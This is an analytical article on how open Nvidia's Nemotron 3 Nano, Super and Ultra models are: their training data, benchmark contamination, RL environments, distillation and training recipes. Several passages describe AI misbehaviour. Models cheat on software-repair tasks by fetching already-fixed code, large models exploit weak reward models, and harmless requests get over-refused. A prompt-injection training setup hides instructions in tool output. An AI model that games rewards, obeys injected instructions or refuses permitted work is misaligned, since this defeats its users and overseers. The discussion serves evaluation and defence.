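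Nvidia also used private data to make other datasets. For instance, it had a DeepSeek model generate training examples from HackerRank's problems, and Ultra's post-training data includes 1.6 million translation examples from TAUS.

Nvidia says on all three model cards that it is releasing "our final pre-training and post-training data", as outlined in the section that lists the datasets. This claim is hard to accept as written. For Super and Ultra, that section includes private datasets, and elsewhere on the cards Nvidia says that it has released "major portions" of the pretraining and fine-tuning data and "disclosed" all datasets.

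"Major portions" is consistent with the arithmetic. "Disclosed" means only that Nvidia has named or at least described a dataset. "Final" may refer to the last version of each dataset that Nvidia chose to publish, but many readers will take it to mean all the training data.

### Getting hold of the published data

Nemotron-CC-v2, which holds about half of all the published tokens, is gated. To download it, users must log in to Hugging Face, share their contact details, accept Nvidia's data agreement and confirm that they will use the data "for model training purposes only".

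This condition is awkward for auditors who have no plans to train anything, such as a researcher searching the text for leaked test questions or an author searching it for a book. Further down the page, Nvidia says that people may use the data to train and evaluate models, which would cover some audits but perhaps not the author's search.

Accepting the conditions may not be enough to get access. Crepaldi reported in *Request for access to Nemotron datasets* that Nvidia had turned down requests for Nemotron-CC-v2 and a second dataset, and asked why. This single, undated report doesn't show how often Nvidia refuses, but a team whose project depends on the data would be safer applying for access first.

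The model cards describe the same arrangement as Lightning's, in which a sample is open and the rest requires approval, but the terms vary. For example, Nvidia's *Nemotron-Pretraining-Specialized-v1.2* is tagged with Creative Commons licences, which don't limit users to model training.

Nvidia didn't publish the text of most of the GitHub code. For the 747 billion tokens of source files in Code-v1, it published a list of where to find them instead. *Constructing a Frontier Code Pretraining Dataset for Fun and Profit*, a post on a personal blog, says the list has about 623 million rows and calls it "more a white elephant than a generous contribution". Each row has the name of a repository (a project's folder on GitHub), the path to a file, and the first seven characters of the ID of one saved version of the project.

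Code-v3 is also a list of references to files. Its 146 million rows take up 8.2 gigabytes, whereas the 173 billion tokens they refer to would take up several hundred gigabytes. Both lists average about 1,200 tokens per file, so the token counts are at least plausible.

To rebuild the datasets, a user has to find each repository, retrieve the right version and extract the file. At 100 files a second, retrieving the 769 million files in the two lists would take about three months. Downloading whole repositories could be faster, but would include a lot of code that Nvidia had filtered out.

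Files that are still online should match Nvidia's copies, because each reference points to a fixed version. But people delete repositories or make them private, and outsiders usually can't recover those files, so a team that starts downloading later will get less of the data.

Without these 920 billion tokens, the text that users can download directly is about 67% of the total on Super's card and 75% of the total on Ultra's.

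Some of the downloadable text also differs from what the models trained on, because Nvidia removed about 10.6% of the translated web text after Nano's training had begun. An auditor who finds a passage in the published data has good evidence that Nvidia had it, but a failed search doesn't prove that Nano wasn't trained on it. The removed pages were mostly uninformative, so the unpublished datasets are a much bigger gap.

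### Test questions in the training data

Outsiders can check for contamination by searching published training data for test questions. Contamination is when a model trains on the questions of a test that its developer later uses to measure it. A contaminated score partly reflects memory, so it can overstate how well the model would do on new questions. If a developer releases only the weights, outsiders have to look for signs of memorisation in the model's answers instead.

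The dataset lists alone raise some doubts. Super's card lists SWE-bench Verified among the public datasets used for training. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix 500 real faults in software projects, and it has no separate training portion. Super scored 60.5% on it. Nvidia collected the dataset in January 2026, after the June 2025 cut-off for Super's pretraining data, so any training on it would have happened in post-training.

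The listing doesn't prove that Super was trained on the 500 tasks, because Nvidia could have used them to find and remove the same tasks from other datasets, or to measure progress during training. However, Nvidia states in the same section that all of the listed data is for training and none is for testing or validation.

Ultra's card no longer lists SWE-bench Verified among the public datasets, but Nvidia names it as one of two sources for a post-training set called "Single-Step SWE Patch Selection". Judging by the name, the model had to choose between proposed fixes. Nvidia should explain how it used the benchmark before anyone relies on Ultra's 71.9% score on it.

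The other scores on Super's card offer a rough check on whether it memorised answers to SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Multilingual contains similar tasks in more programming languages, and Nvidia doesn't list it as training data. Super scored 45.8% on it, about a quarter less than on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B also scored about a quarter less, with 30.8% against 41.9%. If Super had memorised many of the Verified answers, its score should have dropped by more than GPT-OSS-120B's. This is only weak reassurance, because practice on one test may help with the other, and OpenAI hasn't published its model's training data. Running Super on newer faults from the same software projects would be a better check.

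For GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the concern is about the task-seeded questions, which Nvidia says it based only on the tests' "train splits". Some of the tests it names have a train split, including MBPP and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MMLU-Pro has no train split, just about 12,000 test questions and 70 validation questions. Nvidia may have meant the validation questions, which people normally use as worked examples.

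GPQA doesn't have a separate training portion either. On Hugging Face, all its questions are in a split called "train", the site's default name for a dataset's only split, so a researcher who loads it gets the test questions. Nvidia could have excluded the Diamond version and used the rest, but it gives no sign of this on the cards. Until Nvidia clarifies this, its assurance about training splits does little to support the 11-point gain on GPQA in its experiment with these questions.

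Even if Nvidia started from test questions, the new questions are not necessarily copies. DeepSeek and Qwen models wrote them, and they could have kept a question's wording, changed its numbers, or borrowed only its topic. Anyone with access to the synthetic questions could find out in four steps:

1. Search them for long runs of words from the GPQA test, to find direct copies.
2. Use a model that compares texts by meaning to find paraphrases.
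3. Read the closest matches, because two questions on the same topic can look similar to software without sharing an answer.
4. Compare Ultra's score on the test questions that have a close match with its score on those that don't.

The search would take little compute, because the main set of these questions has only 6.7 billion tokens and GPQA is tiny. The last step is the most informative, since it tests whether the overlap affected the score. The matched questions might be easier, so it would help to compare results on the same two groups from a model that had not trained on this data.

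Other entries suggest that Nvidia trained Ultra on the format of a test rather than on its questions. Ultra's post-training data includes about 400,000 examples named after RULER, a test of finding information in very long texts, and another set named after AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. Mercor supplied tasks similar to those in Terminal Bench, which tests how well a model can operate a computer through typed commands. Ultra scored 94.7% on RULER at a length of a million tokens. Such practice isn't cheating and may teach useful skills, but it makes the score a weaker measure of how well Ultra handles long documents in general.

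Nvidia also used IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, as a source of training data. The model card reports Ultra's score on a different instruction test, IFBench. This avoids the most obvious problem, which is testing the model on a source of its own training data.

Outsiders can't run a search like this on the private data. Nvidia used a private dataset called Scale HLE to generate more training examples for Super. HLE usually stands for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult expert questions that the data company Scale AI helped create. Nvidia doesn't say whether the dataset contains questions from the exam, questions that the organisers rejected, or new ones in the same style. It reports exam scores of 18.3% for Super and 26.7% for Ultra without tools, but only Nvidia and its supplier can check whether the training data contained any of the exam's questions.

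## The post-training data, environments and teacher models

For post-training, Nvidia published millions of example answers, RL tasks with the software that scores them, and the reward models that score chat answers. It doesn't appear to have published the specialist teachers it used in Ultra's last major training stage. A teacher is a model whose outputs or probabilities help train another model. Teachers also generated most of the example answers, and nearly all of these teachers are other companies' models, especially DeepSeek's and OpenAI's.

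### The published collections

Nvidia released new post-training data with each model. With Ultra, it listed a collection called Nemotron-Posttraining-v3. Users can't rely on the name to identify the contents, because Nvidia already had a Nemotron-Post-Training-v3 collection on Hugging Face in March 2026, three months before Ultra came out. It had eight items then, and Nvidia described it as Nano's data. Citations of the collection should therefore include the download date.

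In a guide, Nvidia advises users who need only one skill to use Nemotron-SFT-Math-v3 for mathematics, Nemotron-SFT-SWE-v2 for repairing software or Nemotron-SFT-Agentic-v2 for using tools.

Ultra's RL tasks are in a separate dataset, Nemotron-RL-Ultra-Training-Blends. According to Nvidia's online training guide, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the dataset has one file for each of seven stages. Some of the mathematics tasks are placeholders, which an included script fills in from two outside collections, DAPO-Math-17k and Skywork-OR1. The script works only as long as both collections stay online.

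The table shows some of the largest sets of SFT examples that Nvidia describes in Ultra's technical report and model card, along with a few smaller ones. Nvidia trained on these sets, but it doesn't say for each one whether the public version is complete.

| Kind of example | Number | Models that wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition programming | 3.5 million | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Science, without tools | 2.1 million | GPT-OSS, Kimi-K2 |
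| Mathematics, without tools | 1.9 million | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale |
| Mathematics, with tools | 1.8 million | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Chat | 1.3 million | GLM-5 |
| Code for designing chips | 1.2 million | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B |
| Translated mathematics, code and science | 1.2 million | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Tasks in a computer terminal | 370,000 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Safety | 135,000 | Several, including GPT-OSS-120B |

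Kimi comes from Moonshot AI and GLM from Z.ai, both Chinese companies.

The card gives sizes for 56 post-training sets, totalling about 25 million examples, but its language table totals only 9.8 million, of which 8.6 million are in English. The training settings suggest that the lower figure is closer to what Ultra saw during SFT. Nvidia packed the examples into 224,000 long sequences, which hold about 70 billion tokens at most. The average example would be about 7,100 tokens long if there were 9.8 million, but only 2,800 if there were 25 million, which is short for data with so much written-out reasoning. Nvidia probably trained on a selection, and some of the listed sets were for RL.

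### From a bug report to a training example

Software repair is a good example of how Nvidia makes SFT data, because *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes the filters in detail. Nvidia took reports of real software faults from four public collections, including SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench. A report might say, for example, that a calendar program rejects 29 February.

Two models then tried to repair the faults. MiniMax-M2.5, from the Chinese company MiniMax, reasons before it acts, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B does not. Each used an agent program such as OpenHands, which runs the model's commands on a copy of the project and returns the output. To fix the calendar, the model might search for the code that checks dates, change a line, run the tests and submit the change. The record of these steps, called a trajectory, can become a training example.

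A model can finish a task and still show habits that Nvidia doesn't want Ultra to learn. Nvidia therefore ran a program over the trajectories to decide which to keep. It looks for these problems:

- The trajectory doesn't end with a valid submission.
- The model used commands such as "git fetch" or "git clone", which could download a later version of the project with the fault already repaired.
- It kept switching between editing and testing without getting anywhere.
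- It spent most of its turns reading and hardly edited anything.
- Many of its tool calls were malformed.
- It left debugging statements in the final change.
- It edited the code but never ran a test.

Nvidia doesn't list passing the project's tests as a condition. It may have checked this at an earlier step, but if it didn't, a tidy trajectory with a faulty repair could pass the filter. The card also lists six sets called "SWE Unverified", so Nvidia probably trained on some repairs it hadn't checked. Five of them have about 135,000 examples in total, and Nvidia doesn't give the size of the sixth.

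Nvidia relied even more on a single outside model, DeepSeek-V3.2, for the terminal conversations. The company adapted some of the tasks from its older mathematics and coding data, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the others. The model then carried out the tasks by typing commands into a live terminal, reading the output and trying again when something failed. This teaches Ultra to recover from errors, which it couldn't learn from a list of correct commands. The drawback is that many of the tasks also came from DeepSeek-V3.2.

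This data is hard to find because no dataset on the model card has 370,000 examples. The dataset with the closest source material has no stated size, and Nvidia lists the model that generated it as "OpenReasoningv2", which looks like the name of a dataset.

### RL environments and how they score

Nvidia publishes its RL environments in NeMo Gym, a free software library. The library has three kinds of server. One runs the model, another provides the tools and scoring for a task, and the third manages the exchange between them, so a developer can swap in a different model without rewriting the tasks. Nvidia added more than 70 environments and Ultra's training datasets on the day it released Ultra.

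By November 2026, Nvidia listed more than 100 environments. They use several kinds of scoring:

| Environment | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| math_formal_lean | Write a formal proof | The Lean proof checker accepts or rejects it |
| code_gen | Solve a programming contest problem | The software runs the code |
| workplace_assistant | Complete one of 690 office tasks with 27 tools and five databases | Fixed rules check whether the task is complete |
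| abstention | Answer a question or admit not knowing | A language model assigns one of three reward levels |
| over_refusal_detection | Respond to a safe request | A language model checks for needless refusals |
| genrm_compare | Answer a chat message | A reward model compares pairs of answers |

Many environments in the catalogue are tests, such as GPQA Diamond, and a developer who trains on one of them can no longer use it to evaluate the trained model. Other environments need outside services, including a commercial search engine. Nvidia also warns that NeMo Gym is in early development and that users should expect bugs and incomplete documentation.

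The calendar fault can also serve as an RL task. In the version Nvidia used to train its software teacher, the model receives the fault report and a copy of the project, and has up to 200 turns to fix the fault. The environment then runs tests that the model hasn't seen, and the attempt scores 1 if the fix passes and 0 if it fails.

A score of 1 doesn't mean much by itself, because the task may be easy. Nvidia uses a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. If the model makes 16 attempts, as in Ultra's main RL stage, and four pass, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to these differences. The standard method also divides the differences by the spread of the scores. If all 16 attempts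 pass, or all fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Before training its competitive coding teacher, Nvidia removed every problem that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts, which left only 3,500.

A model can also score 1 by cheating, because the faults are real ones that programmers have already repaired, and the project's later history may contain the fix. Nvidia deleted that history from the copy and blocked commands that could download it again. It also excluded attempts that ran out of turns or time, and penalised malformed tool calls even in successful attempts.

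The abstention environment teaches a model when not to answer. Nvidia doesn't give the values of the three rewards, but suppose a correct answer gets 1, a wrong answer 0, and an admission of not knowing 0.3. Guessing then has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance only if the model has more than a 30% chance of being right. Raising the reward for admitting ignorance makes the model more cautious, and Nvidia adjusted this reward during training to balance accuracy against made-up answers.

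### Reward models for chat

A program can't check whether a chat answer is helpful, so Nvidia uses a reward model it calls a GenRM. The GenRM takes a conversation and two possible replies, generates written reasoning about them, then scores each reply and ranks the two. Users can also supply principles for it to apply, such as a preference for short answers.

The GenRM that Nvidia published with Super is a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen3 and has 235 billion parameters. For Ultra, Nvidia made a new GenRM from the post-SFT version of Ultra, because it had found that larger models are better at exploiting a weaker reward model, for instance by writing in a style that scores well without being more useful. The new GenRM is a better judge for a model of Ultra's size, but it is as large as Ultra, so a small lab may prefer the older one.

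Nvidia also used the older reward model to make SFT data. GLM-5 generated four replies to each chat message, and the reward model picked the best. In some longer conversations, Nvidia kept weaker replies in the earlier turns and trained Ultra only on the final reply, so that it would learn to respond well after a poor answer. Developers who want to train their own reward model can start with the HelpSteer3 and Nemotron-RLHF-GenRM-v1 datasets.

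### Ultra's training, step by step

Nvidia changed its post-training method between Super and Ultra. It had found that when one RL run covers many skills, each skill gets only a few tasks in each batch and improves slowly. For Ultra, it trained separate specialists and then combined what they had learned:

1. **SFT.** Ultra's base model trained on the example answers. This first version of the finished model is called the student.
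2. **RL with checkable rewards.** The student practised in all of the environments together, with 16 attempts at each of 512 tasks per batch.
3. **Specialist teachers.** Meanwhile, Nvidia trained more than ten other versions of Ultra, each for one area. The areas include software engineering, office work, web search, terminal use, chat, science and resistance to hidden instructions.
4. **Warm-up.** The student trained briefly on examples from the teachers' own training data.
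5. **On-policy distillation.** The student wrote answers, and the teacher for that area scored every token. The student from step 2 filled in as the teacher for areas without a specialist.
6. **Second round.** Nvidia trained further teachers from the improved student and repeated the distillation with both old and new teachers.

After this, Nvidia trained only a small add-on that speeds up text generation.

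In ordinary distillation, the student copies answers that the teacher wrote. It never sees what to do after a mistake of its own, because those mistakes aren't in the teacher's answers. On-policy distillation avoids this problem by having the student write. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, training maximises a quantity equivalent to

$$J=\sum_{i}w_i\,\operatorname{E}\left[\sum_{t}\log\frac{T_i(y_t\mid c_t)}{S(y_t\mid c_t)}\right]$$

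Here, $i$ is one of the areas, $w_i$ is its weight, $T_i$ is its teacher and $S$ is the student. The student generates an answer to a task from that area. For each token $y_t$ in the answer, the formula takes the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token divided by the student's. Both probabilities are conditional on the preceding text, $c_t$, which includes the task. The symbol $\operatorname{E}$ stands for the average over many tasks and answers.

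If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 80%, the logarithm is about 0.47, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 10%, the logarithm is about −1.61, and training makes it less likely. On average, the sum can't rise above zero, and it reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

A teacher model gives the student much more feedback than RL does. In RL, a repair attempt of 50,000 tokens gets a single score, which doesn't show where the attempt went wrong, whereas a teacher scores each of the 50,000 tokens. For Ultra, Nvidia found no benefit from more than one attempt per task.

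The table shows Ultra's scores after each stage. GDPval consists of office tasks, BrowseComp of difficult web searches, and LiveCodeBench of programming problems. The OmniScience row shows how often the model avoids making up an answer when it doesn't know.

| Test | After SFT | After RL | After distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
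| GDPval | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| OmniScience, non-hallucination | 4.8 | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 85.5 | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

Distillation worked best for tasks that involve many actions. On Terminal Bench, Ultra scored higher than its teacher, perhaps because skills from the office teacher helped with data tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, Ultra closed only about a sixth of the gap with its teacher. Nvidia says this is because the reasoning teacher had trained on additional solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro that the student was not trained on. The teacher can only score what the student writes, so it has little to reward if the student rarely finds the right line of reasoning.

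The warm-up may contribute more than its name suggests. Distillation raised the GDPval score from 28.9 to 35.3 without the warm-up and to 46.7 with it. The BrowseComp score rose from 31.0 to 33.0 without the warm-up and to 44.4 with it. Nvidia argues that the warm-up makes the student's attempts similar enough to the teacher's own for the teacher's scores to be useful. That is plausible, but the warm-up is also extra training on good examples, which could improve the results by itself. Nvidia doesn't report the student's results between the warm-up and distillation, so outsiders can't separate the two effects.

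Repeating the distillation would require new teachers, because the checkpoints that Nvidia lists for Ultra don't include any of the specialist teachers. Judging by the file names, four of the seven RL files cover the software, reasoning, chat and instruction-following teachers, so a lab could try to train its own versions. The office teacher would be harder to recreate because it was trained on the output of a "strong model" that Nvidia doesn't name.

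A lab with a smaller Nemotron model could use the finished Ultra as its teacher instead. This wouldn't repeat Ultra's training, but it might be more useful in practice. Nvidia did something similar with the base models when it made Super VL.

### Reliance on other developers' models

DeepSeek's models helped to write about 44% of the examples in the post-training sets with a stated size, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models helped to write about 42%. At least one of the two was used for about 76%. These shares count examples, not tokens, and exclude 42 sets with no stated size, but they show that Nvidia depends heavily on two other developers.

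Most of these teachers have downloadable weights, so another lab can run them on new tasks or replace them with better ones. A few sets also involved closed models. GPT-5.5 wrote answers for one mathematics set, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 contributed to a private set of search tasks, and Claude 4 Sonnet filtered the chip-design code. Those sets will be harder to recreate if the companies withdraw the models.

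The card also lists "Nemotron 5.5" as the source of three mathematics sets, but Nvidia has not published a model with that name. In the technical report, Nvidia attributes what appears to be the same kind of data to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so at least some of these entries may be mistakes.

A student model can also learn to repeat opinions in its teachers' outputs. Nvidia audited its synthetic data and found that some teachers occasionally generated reasoning or answers that sided with "specific political entities" or promoted nationalistic narratives. It then searched for certain keywords and text patterns and removed every trajectory that matched.

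Nvidia doesn't say which models were responsible, how many examples it removed, or which words it searched for. This kind of filter should catch slogans and set phrases, but it is much less likely to catch an answer that leaves out an inconvenient event or presents one side's view in neutral language. Researchers can look for such answers in the public data, for example by comparing how different teachers respond to the same political question. They can't do this when a developer publishes only the weights.

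Nvidia uses two other filters on all post-training data. One removes malformed examples, such as those that call a tool without defining it. The other removes reasoning that repeats phrases, which Nvidia found to be a strong sign of poor quality.

### Safety data and safety tests

Ultra's safety data starts with about 45,000 English examples that Nvidia had assembled for Super. Nvidia collected the prompts from several sources and assigned each prompt a policy for how to respond. A language model then wrote reasoning that considers the safety guidelines, followed by an answer consistent with the policy.

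For Ultra, Nvidia translated these examples into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. To check the translations, it translated them back into English and compared the results with the originals. It dropped translations with a similarity score below 0.8, which removed 10–15% in each language. It kept about 15,000 examples per language, about 135,000 in total.

Nvidia also lists Korean, Hindi and Brazilian Portuguese as supported languages, but this set has no examples in them. Ultra may apply what it learned in other languages to these three, but a company planning a Korean or Hindi chatbot should test this first.

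At least some of Nvidia's safety data is public. Pongsasit's *nemotron 3 sfted* offers a version of Nano trained further on Nvidia's Nemotron-SFT-Safety-v2 dataset.

One of Ultra's specialist teachers learned to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. In each training task, the user asks for something harmless, and a tool returns text with a hidden instruction to take some other, sensitive action. The model passes if it doesn't take that action, so a model that did nothing would also pass this check.

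Nvidia used Super to write the hidden instructions and kept only those that worked on Nano, so some of the attacks may be too easy for Ultra. Nvidia doesn't include a prompt-injection score in its table of distillation results. On the model card, it warns that Ultra's training to follow instructions makes it more susceptible to prompt injection and to attempts to get around its safety training, and advises users to add their own safeguards.

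Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (1 December 2026) provides the most detailed outside measurements. It covers Nemotron 3.5 models rather than the original three. The measurements are still relevant to Nano because Nvidia built Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on Nano's base model, although the two had different post-training.

Scale tested Lightning on FORTRESS, its own benchmark, which has 500 dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones that look similar. Lower scores are better on both halves. Lightning's risk score was 25.8 with reasoning on and 56.4 with it off. Operators who turn reasoning off to save time and money may therefore also make the model much less safe.

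Scale then trained the models further. Lightning's risk score fell to 15.3 with reasoning on and to 38.1 with it off. With reasoning on, Lightning also refused 12.5% of the harmless requests, up from 8.0%. SFT alone had lowered the risk score to 20.8 without adding refusals, a compromise some users may prefer.

Scale also tested Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on requests to sort people by traits such as religion or national origin. Bolt declined 8% of them before the extra training and 59% afterwards, when it still completed 99.8% of lawful versions of the same tasks. It declined 54% of the requests in two areas that Scale had left out of the training data, so the training generalised beyond the cases it covered. The training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186.

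Scale has a commercial interest in these results. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) advertises the same kind of training as a paid service, so the company benefits if the original models look weak and its own versions look strong. Scale also wrote both the FORTRESS benchmark and much of the training data, so the improvement could be larger than it would be on another organisation's test. The reported increase in refusals makes the results more credible, but they still need an independent check.

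In the same post, Scale says that Lightning and Super VL give fewer harmful responses than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, but it gives no scores for those two models. Users of Nemotron 3 can run their own comparison with Model Risk Bench, an open set of safety tests that Nvidia and its partners released in October. They should repeat the tests after any further training, because the small amount of computing that made Bolt more cautious could also make a model less cautious.

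## What the recipes contain and what rerunning them takes

Nvidia keeps the Nemotron 3 recipes in one public GitHub repository. Anyone can run them on the published data, but Nvidia acknowledges in the documentation that doing so won't reproduce Nano, Super or Ultra. Full-size pretraining also takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours for Nano and millions for Ultra, where a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one of the chips used for training. For most teams, the repository is more useful as a source of working code and tested settings for smaller jobs.

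### Running a recipe

The front page of Nvidia's documentation, *Nemotron Training Recipes*, lists a recipe for each of the three models, along with recipes for Nemotron 3.5 and for fine-tuning search models. Users can run each stage of a recipe separately.

| | Nano | Super | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages with code | Pretraining, SFT, RL | Pretraining, SFT, RL, conversion to 8-bit and 4-bit, evaluation | Pretraining, SFT, RL with distillation, conversion to 4-bit |
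| Long-document training | Settings only | Commands, but some data is missing | Settings only |
| GPUs for pretraining | 16 in the example | At least 32 or 64, depending on the guide | 768 by default |
| Packaged software | Ready-made | Ready-made | Users build it themselves |

For Super, the steps in Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super Training Recipe* are roughly these:

1. Download the repository and install its software.
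2. Write a short settings file with the cluster's name, the account to charge, and the number of machines and GPUs. The commands assume that the cluster runs Slurm, a common program for sharing machines among users.
3. Run `uv run nemotron super3 data prep pretrain`, which converts the text to tokens and saves them in files that the training software can read quickly.
4. Add `--dry-run` to the training command to preview the job without starting it.
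5. Run `uv run nemotron super3 pretrain`, then prepare the data for SFT and RL and run those stages in the same way.
6. Run `uv run nemotron super3 eval` to test the result.

The pretraining step consists of two main phases and two short runs on long documents. Each of the four has its own configuration file, and each after the first starts from the last checkpoint of the one before.

A plain text file defines the data mixture by listing each dataset's name, location and weight, so adding a dataset takes only one more entry.

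The software also records its outputs in Weights & Biases, an online log for training experiments, and links each checkpoint to the prepared data and the earlier checkpoint it came from. A team that has changed the data mixture several times can then trace which version produced its best model.

Outsiders can check some of Nvidia's test scores without training a model, because Nvidia has published the configuration files for Super's evaluations and a tutorial on reproducing them. An exact match is unlikely, since Nvidia's published figures vary. Super's base model scores 75.65 on MMLU-Pro in the technical report and 74.65 in the recipe documentation, so a team that gets within a point of either score has probably set up the test correctly.

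The documentation contains some outdated and conflicting information. Super's recipe page still describes the weights as "coming soon". Nano's page gives two figures for the number of experts per layer (8 and 128) and two for the length of the training sequences (4,000 and 8,192 tokens). Where the figures conflict, the configuration files are a better guide because the software reads them.

### Training on the published data alone

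Nvidia warns in its pretraining guide for Nano (*Stage 0*) that the recipe uses only open data and that "results will differ" from the technical report. It gives the same warning for Super, but also calls Super's recipe "complete" and "reproducible". Those descriptions are fair if they mean that two teams can run the same code on the same public data and compare results, but neither should expect to match Super's scores.

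In Super's pretraining guide (*Stage 0*), Nvidia estimates that the released data comes to 8–10 trillion tokens, or about 40–50% of the 25 trillion that Super trained on. The correct percentage for those token counts is 32–40%. Both ranges are lower than the 71–73% estimated from the model cards, mainly because the 25 trillion counts text again each time Super trained on it.

Code is the most serious gap. Nvidia says Super's recipe lacks data for four categories: GitHub code, which made up about 14% of the original mixture, and academic text, a set of older web collections and code from web pages, at about 2% each. Nano's recipe also leaves out the code collections. A team that ran either recipe unchanged would get a base model trained on far less code than Nvidia's, and might wrongly blame the training settings for its poor coding scores.

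Nvidia's guides for Super and Ultra both list code from web pages as missing, even though Nvidia published such code in CC-Code-v1. Users can easily add that dataset to the mixture file, along with the synthetic code in Code-v2. The GitHub files are harder to add because Nvidia released many of them only as references.

Ultra's recipe has two larger gaps. Nvidia says in its *Nemotron 3 Ultra Training Recipe* that it left out the long-document stage because the data is not open. Part of that data is a set of questions about long documents that Nvidia also used for Nano and Super. Super's recipe has commands for its long-document stage, but users will presumably have to supply these questions, which made up 20% of the mixture. The repository's pipeline for generating long-document data for a different model, Nano Omni, might be a good place to start.

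The second gap is in post-training. Nvidia states in its documentation that RL is "not fully replicated", because the specialist teachers and other intermediate checkpoints are unpublished. The recipe covers one round of distillation with a few teachers instead of two rounds with more than ten. In a post promoting its newer Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia calls the same post-training recipe "fully disclosed". The documentation is more accurate, because the technical report describes the method at length but users can't run all of it with what Nvidia has released.

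### The main pretraining settings

The learning rate is probably the most damaging setting to get wrong. Training can become unstable if it is too high, and if it is too low, the model learns slowly, which wastes computing time. Nvidia raised the rate gradually at the start, held it at its peak for most of the run, and lowered it over the last 5 trillion tokens.

| | Nano | Super | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
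| Tokens per batch | 25.2 million | 25.2 million | 25.2 million |
| Tokens spent raising the learning rate | 8.4 billion | 200 billion | 200 billion |
| Peak learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00045 | 0.00025 |
| Final learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0000045 | 0.0000025 |
| Long-document stage | 121 billion tokens | 51 billion tokens | 33 billion tokens |
| Arithmetic | 16-bit | Mostly 4-bit | Mostly 4-bit |

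The peak falls as the models get larger. A team training a model of an intermediate size could start with a value in between, then test it in short runs.

For Super and Ultra, the learning rate falls according to

$$\eta(x)=\eta_{\min}+(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})(1-\sqrt{x})$$

where $x$ is the fraction of the final 5 trillion tokens that the model has already seen, and $\eta_{\max}$ and $\eta_{\min}$ are the peak and final rates. The drop is steep at first. A quarter of the way through, Ultra's learning rate is already down to about half its peak.

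In the long-document stage, the learning rate stays at its final value. According to *Nemotron 3 Super*, Nvidia first trained Super on 34 billion tokens in sequences of about a million tokens each. This slightly hurt its mathematics scores, so Nvidia added 17 billion tokens that alternated between very long sequences and short ones of about 4,000 tokens. For Ultra, Nvidia mixed in short sequences from the start.

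Super's base model is a weighted average of checkpoints from a 500-billion-token stretch of training, rather than the last checkpoint. While the learning rate was at its peak, such averages scored 2–4 points higher than single checkpoints across 12 tests. They gave Nvidia a better measure of progress without several trial runs with a falling learning rate, which would have taken up to 16% as much compute as pretraining. The advantage had mostly disappeared by the end of the run, so a small team can skip averaging for the final model without losing much.

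### How 4-bit training works

Most of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers. Using fewer bits per number speeds up the multiplications and reduces the data the chip has to move, but makes the numbers less exact.

Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, has only these values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Each group of 16 numbers shares a scale factor, which multiplies these values so that they can represent larger or smaller numbers. If the largest number in a group is 0.03 and the scale factor is 0.005, the group can contain 0.03, 0.02, 0.015, 0.01 and a few smaller values, so 0.012 has to become either 0.01 or 0.015.

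Gradients are the numbers that determine how each weight should change. Nvidia rounds them up or down at random, because always rounding to the nearest value could introduce a consistent error. For example, 0.012 is 40% of the way from 0.01 to 0.015, so it becomes 0.015 in 40% of cases and 0.01 in the other 60%, which averages out to 0.012. In one of the multiplications, Nvidia also mixes the numbers to spread out unusually large values. Otherwise, a single large value would force a large scale factor on its group, and most of the other 15 numbers would round to zero.

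The chip adds up the products in a more exact format, as Nvidia explains in *NVFP4 Pretraining with Megatron Bridge*. Some parts of the model don't use 4-bit at all. In Super, Nvidia kept these in 16-bit:

- the last 15% of the layers, to keep training stable
- the projections in the attention layers
- the embeddings
- the projections that compress data on its way into the experts and expand it again afterwards
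- the extra layers that predict more than one token ahead

The output step of the Mamba layers uses 8-bit precision because too many of its values rounded to zero in smaller experiments. Nvidia followed the same recipe for Ultra, where the last 15% of layers is 16 of 108.

To measure how much the rounding raises Ultra's loss, the measure of prediction error during training, Nvidia took copies of the model at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to 16-bit, and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. Their loss was on average less than 0.4% below that of the 4-bit model, a small difference given how much less computing 4-bit arithmetic takes. This is only an approximation of the rounding's full effect, because Nvidia didn't train a second Ultra in 16-bit from the start. For the copies from 5 and 10 trillion tokens, the gap was still growing slowly, from just under 0.3% to just over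 it, so the full difference could be somewhat larger.

The copy from 16 trillion tokens ended only 0.03% away from the 4-bit model. This isn't good evidence for 4-bit, even though it looks like the best result of the three, because training was going wrong in both formats at that point.

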